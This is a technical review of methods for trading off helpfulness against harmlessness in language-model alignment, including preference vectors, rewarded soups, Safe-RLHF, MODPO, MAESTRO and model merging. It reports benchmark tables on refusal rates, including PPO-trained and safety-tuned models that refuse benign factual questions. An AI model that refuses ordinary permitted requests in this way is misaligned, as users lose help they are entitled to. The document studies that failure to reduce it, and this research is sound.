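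The idea that a badly behaved model also contains something worth keeping predates preference vectors. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) treats an adapter trained on unwanted behaviour as the sum of a general ability and a deficiency. Because subtracting the whole adapter would remove both, the method uses a projection to find the general part and subtracts only the remainder from a normally trained model. Liang and colleagues achieve a similar separation by plain subtraction because they have a matching model for every unwanted one.

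Removing c doesn't always help. If both runs made the model better at answering this kind of question, c would contain that improvement, and the preference vector would leave it out. Experiments would have to show whether c is useful or harmful.

### Comparison with averaging and joint training

Liang and colleagues compared their method with four others:

- Reward Soup, their name for rewarded soups, is an equal average of two PPO models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
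- Safe-RLHF uses PPO to raise helpfulness while a penalty keeps harm below a limit.
- BFPO is a variant of DPO that merges the two sets of labels into a single ranking.
- DPO-safe-first prefers the more helpful answer if both are safe, and otherwise the less harmful one.

All but Reward Soup are forms of joint training. Two reward models scored every method for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores have no natural unit, but because of how the harmlessness scorer was trained, a positive harmlessness score roughly corresponds to a safe answer. GPT-4o also graded answers from 1 to 10, using 900 prompts for each quality. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and the training time on eight H100 GPUs.

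| Method | Helpful (reward model) | Harmless (reward model) | Helpful (GPT-4o) | Harmless (GPT-4o) | Refusal | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.19 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.21 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.07 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.10 | 4 |

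Both judges rated the model made with preference vectors the most helpful, also on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, but they rated Reward Soup more harmless on all three models. Liang and colleagues describe the harmlessness of their method as comparable to that of the baselines, which understates the difference. On GPT-4o's scale, preference vectors scored between 0.07 and 0.28 points higher than Reward Soup on helpfulness and between 0.56 and 1.34 points lower on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was largest on Mistral-7B, where preference vectors scored 7.36 and Reward Soup scored 8.70.

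Preference vectors did much better against the two joint methods that use DPO, BFPO and DPO-safe-first. On every model, they were more helpful and more harmless than either method, according to both the reward models and GPT-4o. The gap in harmlessness on the 8B model was at least 1.5 points on GPT-4o's scale. Liang and colleagues also tried Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxic language, but every method scored between 0.043 and 0.069. BFPO looked about as safe as preference vectors, despite its poor scores elsewhere. The API is a poor test here because dangerous instructions can be written in polite language.

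Most of the main results come from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. The comparison with Reward Soup also changes several things at once, so a developer can't tell from the table which of them matters. Reward Soup uses PPO instead of DPO, has no unwanted models, and adds its two task vectors at half strength.

The saving in time comes mainly from using DPO instead of PPO. The method uses four DPO runs of about an hour each, while Reward Soup uses two PPO runs that take 31 hours in total. Averaging two DPO models would take about two hours. Joint training with DPO is still the fastest choice for a single fixed compromise, but each new compromise takes another hour, so preference vectors take less time once a developer wants more than four compromises.

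### Refusals and human judgements

A model can be harmless just because it refuses too much. To check for this, Liang and colleagues asked each 8B model 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The questions are benign, so refusals are rarely justified. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), so a result of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean the model refused a tenth of the questions.

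Preference vectors scored 0.10 for refusal, about half as much as Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF. Liang and colleagues suggest that the two PPO methods over-optimised harmlessness, because the easiest way to get a high harmlessness score is to say little. BFPO and DPO-safe-first refused even less, at 0.07, but gave many more harmful answers. Preference vectors refused least on the 8B model. They scored 0.16 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.26 on Mistral-7B, and there are no refusal figures for the baselines on those two models.

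For the human study, Liang and colleagues drew ten sets of ten questions, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The judges were volunteer students of computer science or engineering with experience in machine learning. More than three judges ranked each question's answers from best to worst without knowing which model wrote which. An answer's win rate is the share of the other three answers that it beat.

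| Method | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 0.775 | 0.522 |
| BFPO | 0.523 | 0.341 |
| Reward Soup | 0.384 | 0.586 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.318 | 0.550 |

A win rate of 0.775 corresponds to an average rank of about 1.7 out of 4, so the judges clearly found the preference-vector model the most helpful. For harmlessness it came third, with an average rank of about 2.4. The study covers at most 50 questions for each quality and the paper gives no margins of error, so a larger study could easily change the order of the top three for harmlessness. The lead in helpfulness is large enough to be more convincing.

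That lead is also much larger than the one in GPT-4o's grades. Liang and colleagues noticed that people care more about whether the first sentences address the question, while GPT-4o rewards overall completeness. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make a former partner regret a break-up, and the answer warns that this is illegal and could lead to criminal charges. GPT-4o rated the answer favorably, but the human judges didn't. If GPT-4o often rates lectures like this favorably, its grades will understate the advantage of a model that refuses less.

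### A better direction or a longer step

Liang and colleagues tested whether the unwanted models contribute anything. They added only the task vectors of the helpful and harmless models to the base model, at full strength, and compared the result with the full method.

| Base model | Helpful, wanted models only | Helpful, full vectors | Harmless, wanted models only | Harmless, full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
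| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The full vectors scored higher in every case, and harmlessness improved the most. Helpfulness hardly changed on Llama-3.2-3B. Liang and colleagues say the results confirm that both halves of the subtraction are useful.

But the subtraction also makes the vector longer. In the example with two weights, the helpful model's task vector (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24, and the preference vector (4, 0) has a length of 4, which is 1.8 times as much. The same calculation works for the real models, although Liang and colleagues don't make it. If the two opposed task vectors are equally long and have a cosine of ρ, then

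$$\frac{\lVert\phi\rVert}{\lVert\tau_+\rVert}=\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For the measured cosines, this makes the preference vectors 1.71 to 1.85 times as long as the task vectors, while the angle between φ and τ₊ is only 22 to 31 degrees. The comparison was therefore between a moderate step and one over 70% longer in a slightly different direction, so the extra length, rather than the cancellation, could have produced the improvement.

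The base model's scores make this explanation plausible. Without added vectors, Llama-3.2-3B scored −2.27 for harmlessness. The task vectors of the wanted models raised this by 4.2 points. The full vectors raised it by 5.9, about 1.4 times as much, with a step about 1.8 times as long. If gains grow in proportion to step length, or even somewhat more slowly, length alone is enough to explain the full vectors' whole advantage.

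The ablation omits two other comparisons that would separate the explanations. One is to multiply the wanted models' task vectors by about 1.8. The steps would then be equally long, so any remaining difference would come from the direction. The other is to halve the preference vectors. With η = 0.5, the preference vector is d and the wanted model's task vector is c + d, so they differ only in the shared part, c. The unwanted models account for half the training time, and developers could skip training them if a larger coefficient works as well.

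Length also affects how two vectors combine. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model. One had learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse attempts to get round its safety training, and the other had learned from about 9,000 to classify harm. The task vector for refusal was four to five times as long as the one for classification in every layer. With all four merging methods, the merged models resisted 81% to 85% of attacks but lost the ability to classify harm. The paper attributes this to the difference in length. Two coefficients of 1 therefore don't guarantee equal influence. Liang and colleagues used the same amount of data for both preferences, which should limit the problem, but they don't report the lengths of their vectors.

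### Replacing DPO with PPO

The subtraction does not require DPO. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with PPO, training four models against reward models for the two preferences and their opposites.

| Base model | Training | Helpful | Harmless | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
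| Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 0.83 |

On both Llama models, PPO scored higher for helpfulness and harmlessness, but refusal scores on benign factual questions also rose to around 0.7. The two results come from different prompts, which explains part of the apparent contradiction. The reward models scored answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, and that dataset's annotation rules treat an explained refusal as fairly informative. A model can therefore get a high helpfulness score from these reward models even if it refuses most everyday questions and is nearly useless for answering them.

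The PPO results also allow a fairer comparison with Reward Soup, because both use the same kind of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, PPO preference vectors scored 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, compared with 1.81 and 5.57 for Reward Soup. But their refusal score was also higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.19. Reward Soup adds half of each task vector, while a preference vector at η = 1 adds the full difference between two models, so the over-caution could come from adding too much of the vector, and a smaller coefficient might have avoided it.

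PPO vectors were also much harder to reproduce. Liang and colleagues trained the 8B models with three random seeds and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors.

| Vector | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector of the helpful model | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Task vector of the unhelpful model | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Preference vector for helpfulness | 0.999 | 0.257 |
| Preference vector for harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.208 |

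The DPO figures are less surprising given that the data are fixed and every run starts from the same weights. A new seed can change little beyond the order of the examples. PPO learns from answers that the model samples during training, so chance affects the results much more. Liang and colleagues suggest that PPO is also more sensitive to noise in the rewards.

In the PPO column, the task vectors agree fairly well between seeds, but their difference hardly agrees at all. A large c could explain this, because it would make the task vectors similar across seeds but cancel in the subtraction, leaving only d and the random variation of both runs. Assuming that this variation is independent between runs and that the opposed vectors are about equally long, the PPO figures imply that d makes up only about 2% of the squared length of the repeatable change. For DPO on the same model, the cosines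 imply about 85%. On this estimate, which is not in the paper, PPO models trained for opposite preferences moved mostly in the same direction.

One likely reason is that the PPO settings included an additional loss on ordinary text, which pushes every run in the same direction regardless of the reward. PPO also used a learning rate ten times as high. Cancellation works well only when the two runs differ mainly because of their labels. Otherwise, the subtraction removes most of what training reliably changed and keeps the noise from both runs. A cosine of 0.257 is a reason to test several seeds before relying on one, though it doesn't prove that the PPO models behaved differently from seed to seed, because vectors that differ in weight space can still produce similar behaviour.

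DPO may also have an advantage over supervised fine-tuning. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then added the two task vectors. With DPO, the merged model scored about 0.03 lower on each preference than the model trained for that preference alone. With supervised fine-tuning, the drops were 0.11 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. GPT-2 Medium is tiny, and the experiment used plain task vectors rather than differences between opposite models, so it supports using DPO more than it supports using subtraction.

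### The same subtraction for writing style

Preferences about style are easier to study because a program can measure many of them directly. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same construction to five pairs of styles: concise and verbose, easy and hard words, simple and complex sentences, positive and negative sentiment, and polite and rude. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to 7,000 everyday instructions in each style. Wang and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set of answers, and subtracted one model in each pair from the other.

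They start by moving along the line between the two models:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_-+\lambda\,\theta_+=\theta_-+\lambda\,(\theta_+-\theta_-)$$

When λ is between 0 and 1, averaging the two models is the same as adding their difference, scaled by λ, to one of them. The two operations differ when λ is outside that range or when someone adds the vector to another model.

The second possibility shows the cancellation most clearly. Wang and colleagues trained both models of each pair from a pretrained checkpoint that had no instruction training, so each model had to learn to follow instructions as well as to write in its style. The verbose model's task vector contains both changes, but the difference between the verbose and concise models should contain mostly the style. Wang and colleagues could then add this difference to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions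 well.

On everyday instructions, one unit of the length vector lengthened answers by about 163 tokens in the original pair and about 199 tokens in the Instruct model. On school mathematics problems, the effect was only 61 tokens. Averaged over eight combinations of style and task, the vectors kept 58% of their original effect. Vectors from English answers also changed the length and sentence structure of Chinese answers. Style vectors therefore transfer fairly well between models built from the same pretrained model, but a coefficient that suits one task may be too weak for another.

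In the original pairs, the measured style followed λ closely. Wang and colleagues placed the two trained models at 0 and 1 on each scale and compared the results with a straight line from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. The average squared error was 0.007, so a typical deviation was under a tenth of the distance between the two models. Training a new model on mixed data for each setting gave an average error of 0.013. Mixed training was much worse on mathematics and code, but on everyday instructions it followed the line more closely for length, sentiment and politeness. It also can't be used for λ below 0 or above 1, so it avoids the range where large errors are most likely.

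Subtracting one model from the other removes what they have in common, but keeps the effects of every difference between their training sets, including unintended ones. In this experiment, the rude answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote were also strongly negative in sentiment. They scored 2.56 on average on a scale where 4 is very negative, compared with 1.81 for the polite answers and 2.74 for the set written specifically to be negative. A vector for rudeness will therefore also make answers more negative. Similarly, if the less harmful answers in a safety dataset are more often refusals, a preference vector for harmlessness will include a tendency to refuse, which subtracting one model from the other cannot remove.

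Extrapolating beyond two opposite models works only within a limited range. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained pairs of LoRA adapters on Llama-2 7B for five similar qualities. To vary simplicity, for example, they trained one adapter on children's stories and the other on chapters of novels. With the two trained models at 0 and 1, the measured quality rose smoothly between them and stayed predictable out to about −1 and 2. Past these points, perplexity rose sharply and the text became poor.

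Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's scale can be converted to the coefficient η of Liang and colleagues if the base model lies roughly halfway between the two opposites. The midpoint is then η = 0, and the model trained for the preference is at η = 0.5. The default of η = 1 is twice as far from the base model as the trained model is, which is 1.5 on Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's scale. Their upper limit of 2 corresponds to η = 1.5. The limit for DPO vectors could be quite different, since DPO makes smaller changes than training on new kinds of text, but the default already goes well beyond any model that training produced.

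## Training on all the preferences together instead

Joint training needs no such extrapolation. The optimiser works on the compromise model itself, so it can correct whatever that model does badly.

A model trained only for harmlessness loses nothing by refusing everything. Joint training can teach a model when each preference applies, by rewarding help with questions about holidays and caution with questions about explosives in the same run. Separately trained models don't get this training, so adding their weights gives the right behaviour only if the changes happen to be compatible. Nothing in a single-preference run keeps the model's weights close to those of the other models either, and they may drift to a point where no average works well. Even in the example with two weights, where averaging helped, the joint optimum did not lie on the line between the two models.

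### Raising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe-RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the two preferences differently. Helpfulness is something to maximise, and harm is something to keep below a limit. One network, the reward model R, scores helpfulness, and another, the cost model C, scores harm. With b as the limit, and leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the objective is

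$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le b$$

Reinforcement learning can't enforce a limit directly, so the method turns it into a price μ:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\mu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]-b\Big)$$

While the average harm score is above the limit, μ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. At μ = 3, one extra point of harm cancels three points of helpfulness. Once the average falls below the limit, μ falls too, and training gives relatively more weight to helpfulness. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training finds how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness.

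The limit applies to an average over prompts, so many very safe answers can make up for a few dangerous ones. Changing the limit also requires a new PPO run, which takes a lot of compute. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, Safe-RLHF produced safer but less helpful models than preference vectors did.

### Mixing the preference pairs

With DPO, the simplest form of joint training is to put both sets of preference pairs into one run and weight their losses:

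$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{helpful}})+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

Here γ is the share of the loss that goes to helpfulness. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested this on a Llama-3 model in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), with safety prompts from one dataset and helpfulness prompts from another. They also trained on the two preferences one after the other. For both kinds of run, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and built the training pairs from the best and worst.

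| Training | Harmless answers | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, one after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both at once | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on safety and helpfulness together kept nearly all the safety of the sequential run, with a helpfulness win rate 15 points higher. This fits the idea that joint training teaches the model when to apply each preference. The model still scored 14 points lower on helpfulness than the one trained only for helpfulness.

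Huang and colleagues attribute that loss to the prompts. No pair in the mixture favors an answer for being both safe and helpful, so the model can give stock refusals to safety prompts. More than 30% of the sampled answers to those prompts got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't help. They therefore rewrote prompts so that each one called for both qualities, which raised the average score in simultaneous training by 4.6%. Pooling two single-purpose datasets may not be enough, because joint training can only teach a distinction that the data contains.

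### Correcting each pair for the other preference

A more exact method for a chosen balance comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. They call it MODPO, for multi-objective direct preference optimisation. It trains on pairs labelled for one preference and uses a frozen reward model to account for the other. Ordinary DPO passes the quantity βd through the logistic function σ. For two preferences, MODPO replaces it with

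$$\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d-(1-w)\,m\big)$$

The letters d and m have new meanings here:

- w is the preference weight of the objective whose labelled pairs the model trains on, and 1 − w is the weight of the other objective.
- β is the same as in DPO.
- d measures how far training has shifted probability towards the preferred answer. Multiplied by β, it is the difference s_θ(y_w) − s_θ(y_l) from the DPO loss, where the subscript w still stands for "winning".
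- m is the other objective's reward for the preferred answer minus its reward for the rejected one.

The formula follows from the exact solution that DPO uses. If the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of two rewards, the best model satisfies βd = w·Δr + (1 − w)m, where Δr is the difference between the two answers' rewards on the labelled objective. Solving for Δr gives the expression above. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(Δr) is the probability that an annotator picks the winning answer, so the labels are enough to train on.

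Suppose the labels are for helpfulness, and one answer is a point more helpful than the other but two points less harmless, so m = −2. With w = 0.5, the expression starts at 2, which implies an 88% chance that annotators prefer the more helpful answer, but a one-point difference gives only a 73% chance. Over many such pairs, training corrects the mismatch by lowering βd to −0.5, and the model favours the more harmless answer even though every label is about helpfulness. With w = 0.8, βd settles at 0.4 and the model favours the more helpful answer.

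When w is 1, the method is ordinary DPO. Each value of w still needs its own run, which takes about as much computation as a DPO run, apart from the reward model for the other objective, which developers train once and reuse. On a safety dataset of 10,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues found that the method produced fronts at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards, with about a third of the computation.

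### One model that takes the preference weights as input

Developers can avoid a run for every balance by making the preference weights part of the input. They train one model across many balances, and a user picks one afterwards. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]\Big],\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)$$

Training repeatedly samples a set of preference weights w from a distribution p, gives the model those weights as input, and scores its answer by adding up its scores on the individual preferences, weighted by w.

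*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes several ways of giving the user's preference weights to the model. Panacea puts them inside its LoRA adapters. Each adapter is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and Panacea sets some of these strengths from the user's weights. This looks a lot like adding task vectors, since each preference has its own patterns in the model's parameters and the user scales them. But Panacea trains the patterns together, at many settings, so that they work in combination.

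Rewards-in-Context puts target reward scores in the prompt. It labels training answers with their reward scores and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce answers that match the scores in the prompt. At inference, the developer has to convert the user's preference weights into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward. The method only imitates scored examples, so it never optimises the objective above.

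*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) introduces Directional Preference Alignment, which represents a preference as a direction in the space of rewards. With one axis for helpfulness and one for length, the direction (0.8, −0.6) would represent a preference for more helpful, shorter answers. The method samples answers, keeps those that score best along the chosen direction and fine-tunes the model on them. On Mistral-7B, it let users trade helpfulness against length while staying competitive with DPO.

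When the preference weights are in the prompt, one copy of the model can serve users with different wishes at the same time, which a merged model can't do. But the rest of the prompt can weaken a preference's effect. Lee, Cho and Park suggest that this is why their method's lead over earlier ones was widest on a dataset with longer prompts.

### Which preference weights to train on

A model that takes preference weights as input performs best at the balances it is trained on, so its results depend on the distribution p. Lee and colleagues tested three fixed distributions from the Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions over shares that sum to one. One favoured even balances, one favoured extremes and one was uniform. The one that favoured even balances worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the range of trade-offs the model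 could produce collapsed.

Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The parameters α set how likely each balance of preferences is. Before each update to the model, MAESTRO samples answers at eight balances and adjusts α to make the ones that scored worst more likely. It then runs PPO on 64 prompts with balances drawn from the new distribution. When adjusting α, it compares each answer's score on a reward only with other answers' scores on that reward in the same batch, so a reward with larger numbers can't dominate. The model receives the preference weights as plain text, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

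On LLaMA-2-7B, MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, ahead of rewarded soups, *Bone Soups*, Panacea, Rewards-in-Context and a separate model for each balance, though its front for humour against helpfulness was about level with that of *Bone Soups*. When Lee, Cho and Park rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. This makes it less likely that MAESTRO just learned the quirks of the reward models it was trained with.

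When two rewards conflict, however, even the best possible model scores lower at an even balance than at either extreme. A low score therefore does not prove that a balance needs more training, and MAESTRO may keep returning to balances that it can't improve. The extremes can also be unhelpful. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some with full weight on helpfulness, also gave advice about licences at an even balance, and refused with full weight on harmlessness.

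### Mixing data against merging models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches most directly, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They used DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For merging, they sorted the data into five groups and trained a model on each. For joint training, they combined the data in three ways: by a hand-picked ratio, by filtering with a reward model, and by filtering out examples where the preferences conflict.

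The table gives the average relative gain over the starting model across the three qualities. The last two methods split each layer's task vector into a sum of simple patterns and make the patterns from different models perpendicular before adding them. Yang and colleagues developed RESM, which also reduces the influence of noisy changes and sets the number of patterns kept in each layer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
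|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, hand-picked ratio | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Mixed data, reward-model filter | 7.68% | 1.21% |
| Mixed data, conflict filter | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Plain weight average | 7.39% | 0.04% |
| Rewarded soups | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| Task arithmetic | 2.83% | 0.60% |
| TSVM | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

The simple merging methods behind rewarded soups and preference vectors did worse than the best data mixture on both models. The more elaborate merges did better. On Llama-3, the gap between rewarded soups and the best mixture is uncertain, because the mixture's scores on the separate benchmarks imply a gain of about 8.8% instead of 10.16%, which would put rewarded soups slightly ahead.

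The overall gain also hides a difference in what improved. These are the Llama-3 scores behind it:

| Quality | Starting model | Best data mixture | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, average of eight benchmarks | 58.79 | 60.35 | 59.62 |
| Answers without hallucination | 53.50 | 55.60 | 58.20 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 91.16 | 92.10 | 89.92 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 26.97 | 50.11 | 69.27 |

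Yang and colleagues average the last two rows into a single harmlessness score. RESM's large gain on that score comes entirely from refusing fewer benign requests, and on harmful prompts it was slightly less safe than the model it started from. The data mixture was more helpful than RESM, as they acknowledge, and safer on harmful prompts. RESM's lead on hallucination was measured on 500 prompts and could be due to chance. On Mistral, RESM beat the mixture on helpfulness and both parts of harmlessness but was slightly less honest.

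The experiment also isn't a clean test of training on each preference separately. Two of the five merged models were trained on data labelled for two qualities at once, one for helpfulness and honesty and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Llama-3, the helpfulness and harmlessness model gained 9.68% before any merging, nearly as much as the best mixture. Yang and colleagues also tried thirteen merging methods but only three kinds of mixture, which gave merging more chances to produce the best result.

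Results from other fields are mixed. *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable* (2026) reports that merged models often do worse than a model fine-tuned on the full mixture of domains. *OptMerge* (2025), which combines models that handle images, audio and video, finds that merging can beat training on mixed data.

### Branches trained to be merged

Mixture-Trained Merging (MTM, 2026) falls between training on all the preferences together and merging separately trained models. It trains several models, called branches, each on a mixture of data weighted towards its own objective, and then merges them. *Bone Soups* applies the same idea to rewards. MTM also searches for the right mixtures and repeats the whole process.

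A round of MTM has four steps:

1. Train one branch per objective from the current base model. In the first round, each branch sees only its own data.
2. Merge the branches in many different proportions and test every merged model on all the objectives. A search algorithm uses the results so far to pick the next proportions to try.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the new base model.
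4. For each objective, find the merge that does best on it without losing too much on the others, and use its proportions to set that branch's next data mixture.

If the best merge for mathematics in the first round were 70% mathematics, 20% code and 10% instruction following, the mathematics branch would next train on data in those proportions. This assumes that a merged model behaves roughly like one trained on the corresponding data mixture. *MergeMix* reports that merged models accurately predict how a model trained on a given mixture will behave, and uses them to choose a mixture for ordinary joint training. Developers who plan to train jointly can therefore use merging to preview mixtures with little compute.

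Tests of MTM covered mathematics, code and instruction following, with 10,000 examples of each. On both Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, several rounds of MTM gave the highest average score of any method that combined the objectives. TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, averaged 69.0 on Qwen3 and 60.6 on OLMo. *MergeMix*, which trains one model on the chosen mixture, also scored lower than MTM on both.

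The improvement was uneven, with MTM gaining most on instruction following. On a set of 500 hard mathematics problems with Qwen3, it scored 82.4, below both a plain weighted merge (83.1) and the mathematics branch alone (84.4). On a coding benchmark with OLMo, MTM and the plain merge both scored 64.6. When the developers reused the mixtures and proportions on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B without a new search, MTM averaged 37.5, compared with 34.1 for an equal merge and 33.4 for training on an equal mixture. It again scored lower than the merge in mathematics, at 32.0 against 37.0.

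A second test bears more directly on whether a model can learn when to apply each behaviour. The developers trained one OLMo branch to answer directly and another to reason at length before answering. A plain merge of the two lost the ability to switch between these modes, giving answers of nearly the same length whichever one the prompt asked for. Both MTM and training on mixed data kept the modes distinct, and MTM used fewer words in the direct mode.

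The developers conclude that successful merging depends on the branches as well as the merging rule. On Qwen3, merges of single-objective branches scored well only when one branch dominated, while merges of tilted branches also scored well at even proportions. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* similarly argues that developers should choose the length of training and the merging method together. But MTM's experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and its objectives were skills and modes of answering. It is not yet known whether tilted mixtures help as much with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness.

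### Counting the training runs

Supporters of separate training can reply that when a product's requirements change, a new balance needs only new coefficients, and a new preference needs only one or two more training runs. The table compares what each approach requires for M preferences and N balances. The last two columns again assume preference weights in steps of 0.1.

| Approach | Runs for M preferences and N balances | Adding a preference | 2 preferences, 11 balances | 4 preferences, 286 balances |
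|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training or MODPO | N | every balance again | 11 | 286 |
| One model with preference weights as input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewarded soups | M | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *Bone Soups* | M, plus short trials | M + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Preference vectors | 2M | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| MTM | M per round | M + 1 per round | 2 per round | 4 per round |

Safe-RLHF belongs in the first row because each limit on harm requires its own training run. None of these methods needs preference data for every balance between preferences, but the joint ones need all the data or reward models in one place.

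The reply is strong against methods that train a separate model for each balance of preferences, but much weaker against a single model that takes the preference weights as input. Lee and colleagues measured training time for balancing harmlessness against helpfulness on one type of GPU. Eleven separate joint models took 101.9 GPU hours and the two runs for rewarded soups took 18.5, or about 9.3 hours per run in both cases. MAESTRO's single run took 9.0. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context also train a single model, but each took about 20 hours because they use more epochs or extra stages.

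Separate training keeps an advantage when a preference is added. A model that takes preference weights as input needs a new training run on all the rewards, which may change how it handles the old ones. Lee, Cho and Park did find that a model trained on one pair of objectives could follow weights for another pair when only the prompt was changed, and that it covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective in the second pair was new.

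The advantage reverses when the base model changes, because task vectors work only with the base model they were trained from. Moving to a new base means repeating all M or 2M training runs, while the single model needs one. Separate training therefore takes the least compute when a developer keeps the same base model for a long time and adds preferences often, or has the trained models but not the data used to train them.

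## Combining outputs or activations instead of weights

A developer who has several single-preference models can combine their outputs instead of their weights. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the rules for combining probabilities are much better understood than those for adding weights. A developer can also change the activations of a single model, which are the numbers that pass between its layers, and can convert that change into a change to the weights.

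### Multiplying the models' probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the main method for outputs, multi-objective decoding, in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They start from the exact solution that DPO also uses. If model i is optimal for its reward r_i under a KL penalty of strength β, its probability for a response y is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

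where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose all the models have the same β and the same reference model, and a user gives the rewards preference weights w_i that sum to one. The best model for the weighted total reward then has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\Big(\exp\!\big(r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big)^{w_i}$$

By the first equation, each exponential equals Z_i(x)·π_i/π_ref. Substituting this in divides π_ref by itself, because the weights sum to one, so the reference model cancels. The Z_i(x) are the same for every response and only affect the overall scale. What remains is

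$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

The developer therefore needs neither the rewards nor any further training to reach the optimum for a new set of weights.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With equal preference weights, each response gets the square root of the product of its two probabilities: 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224. Dividing by their sum, 0.870, gives combined probabilities of about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. A plain average would give 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so using the product shifts some probability from the third response, on which the models disagree, to the second, on which they agree.

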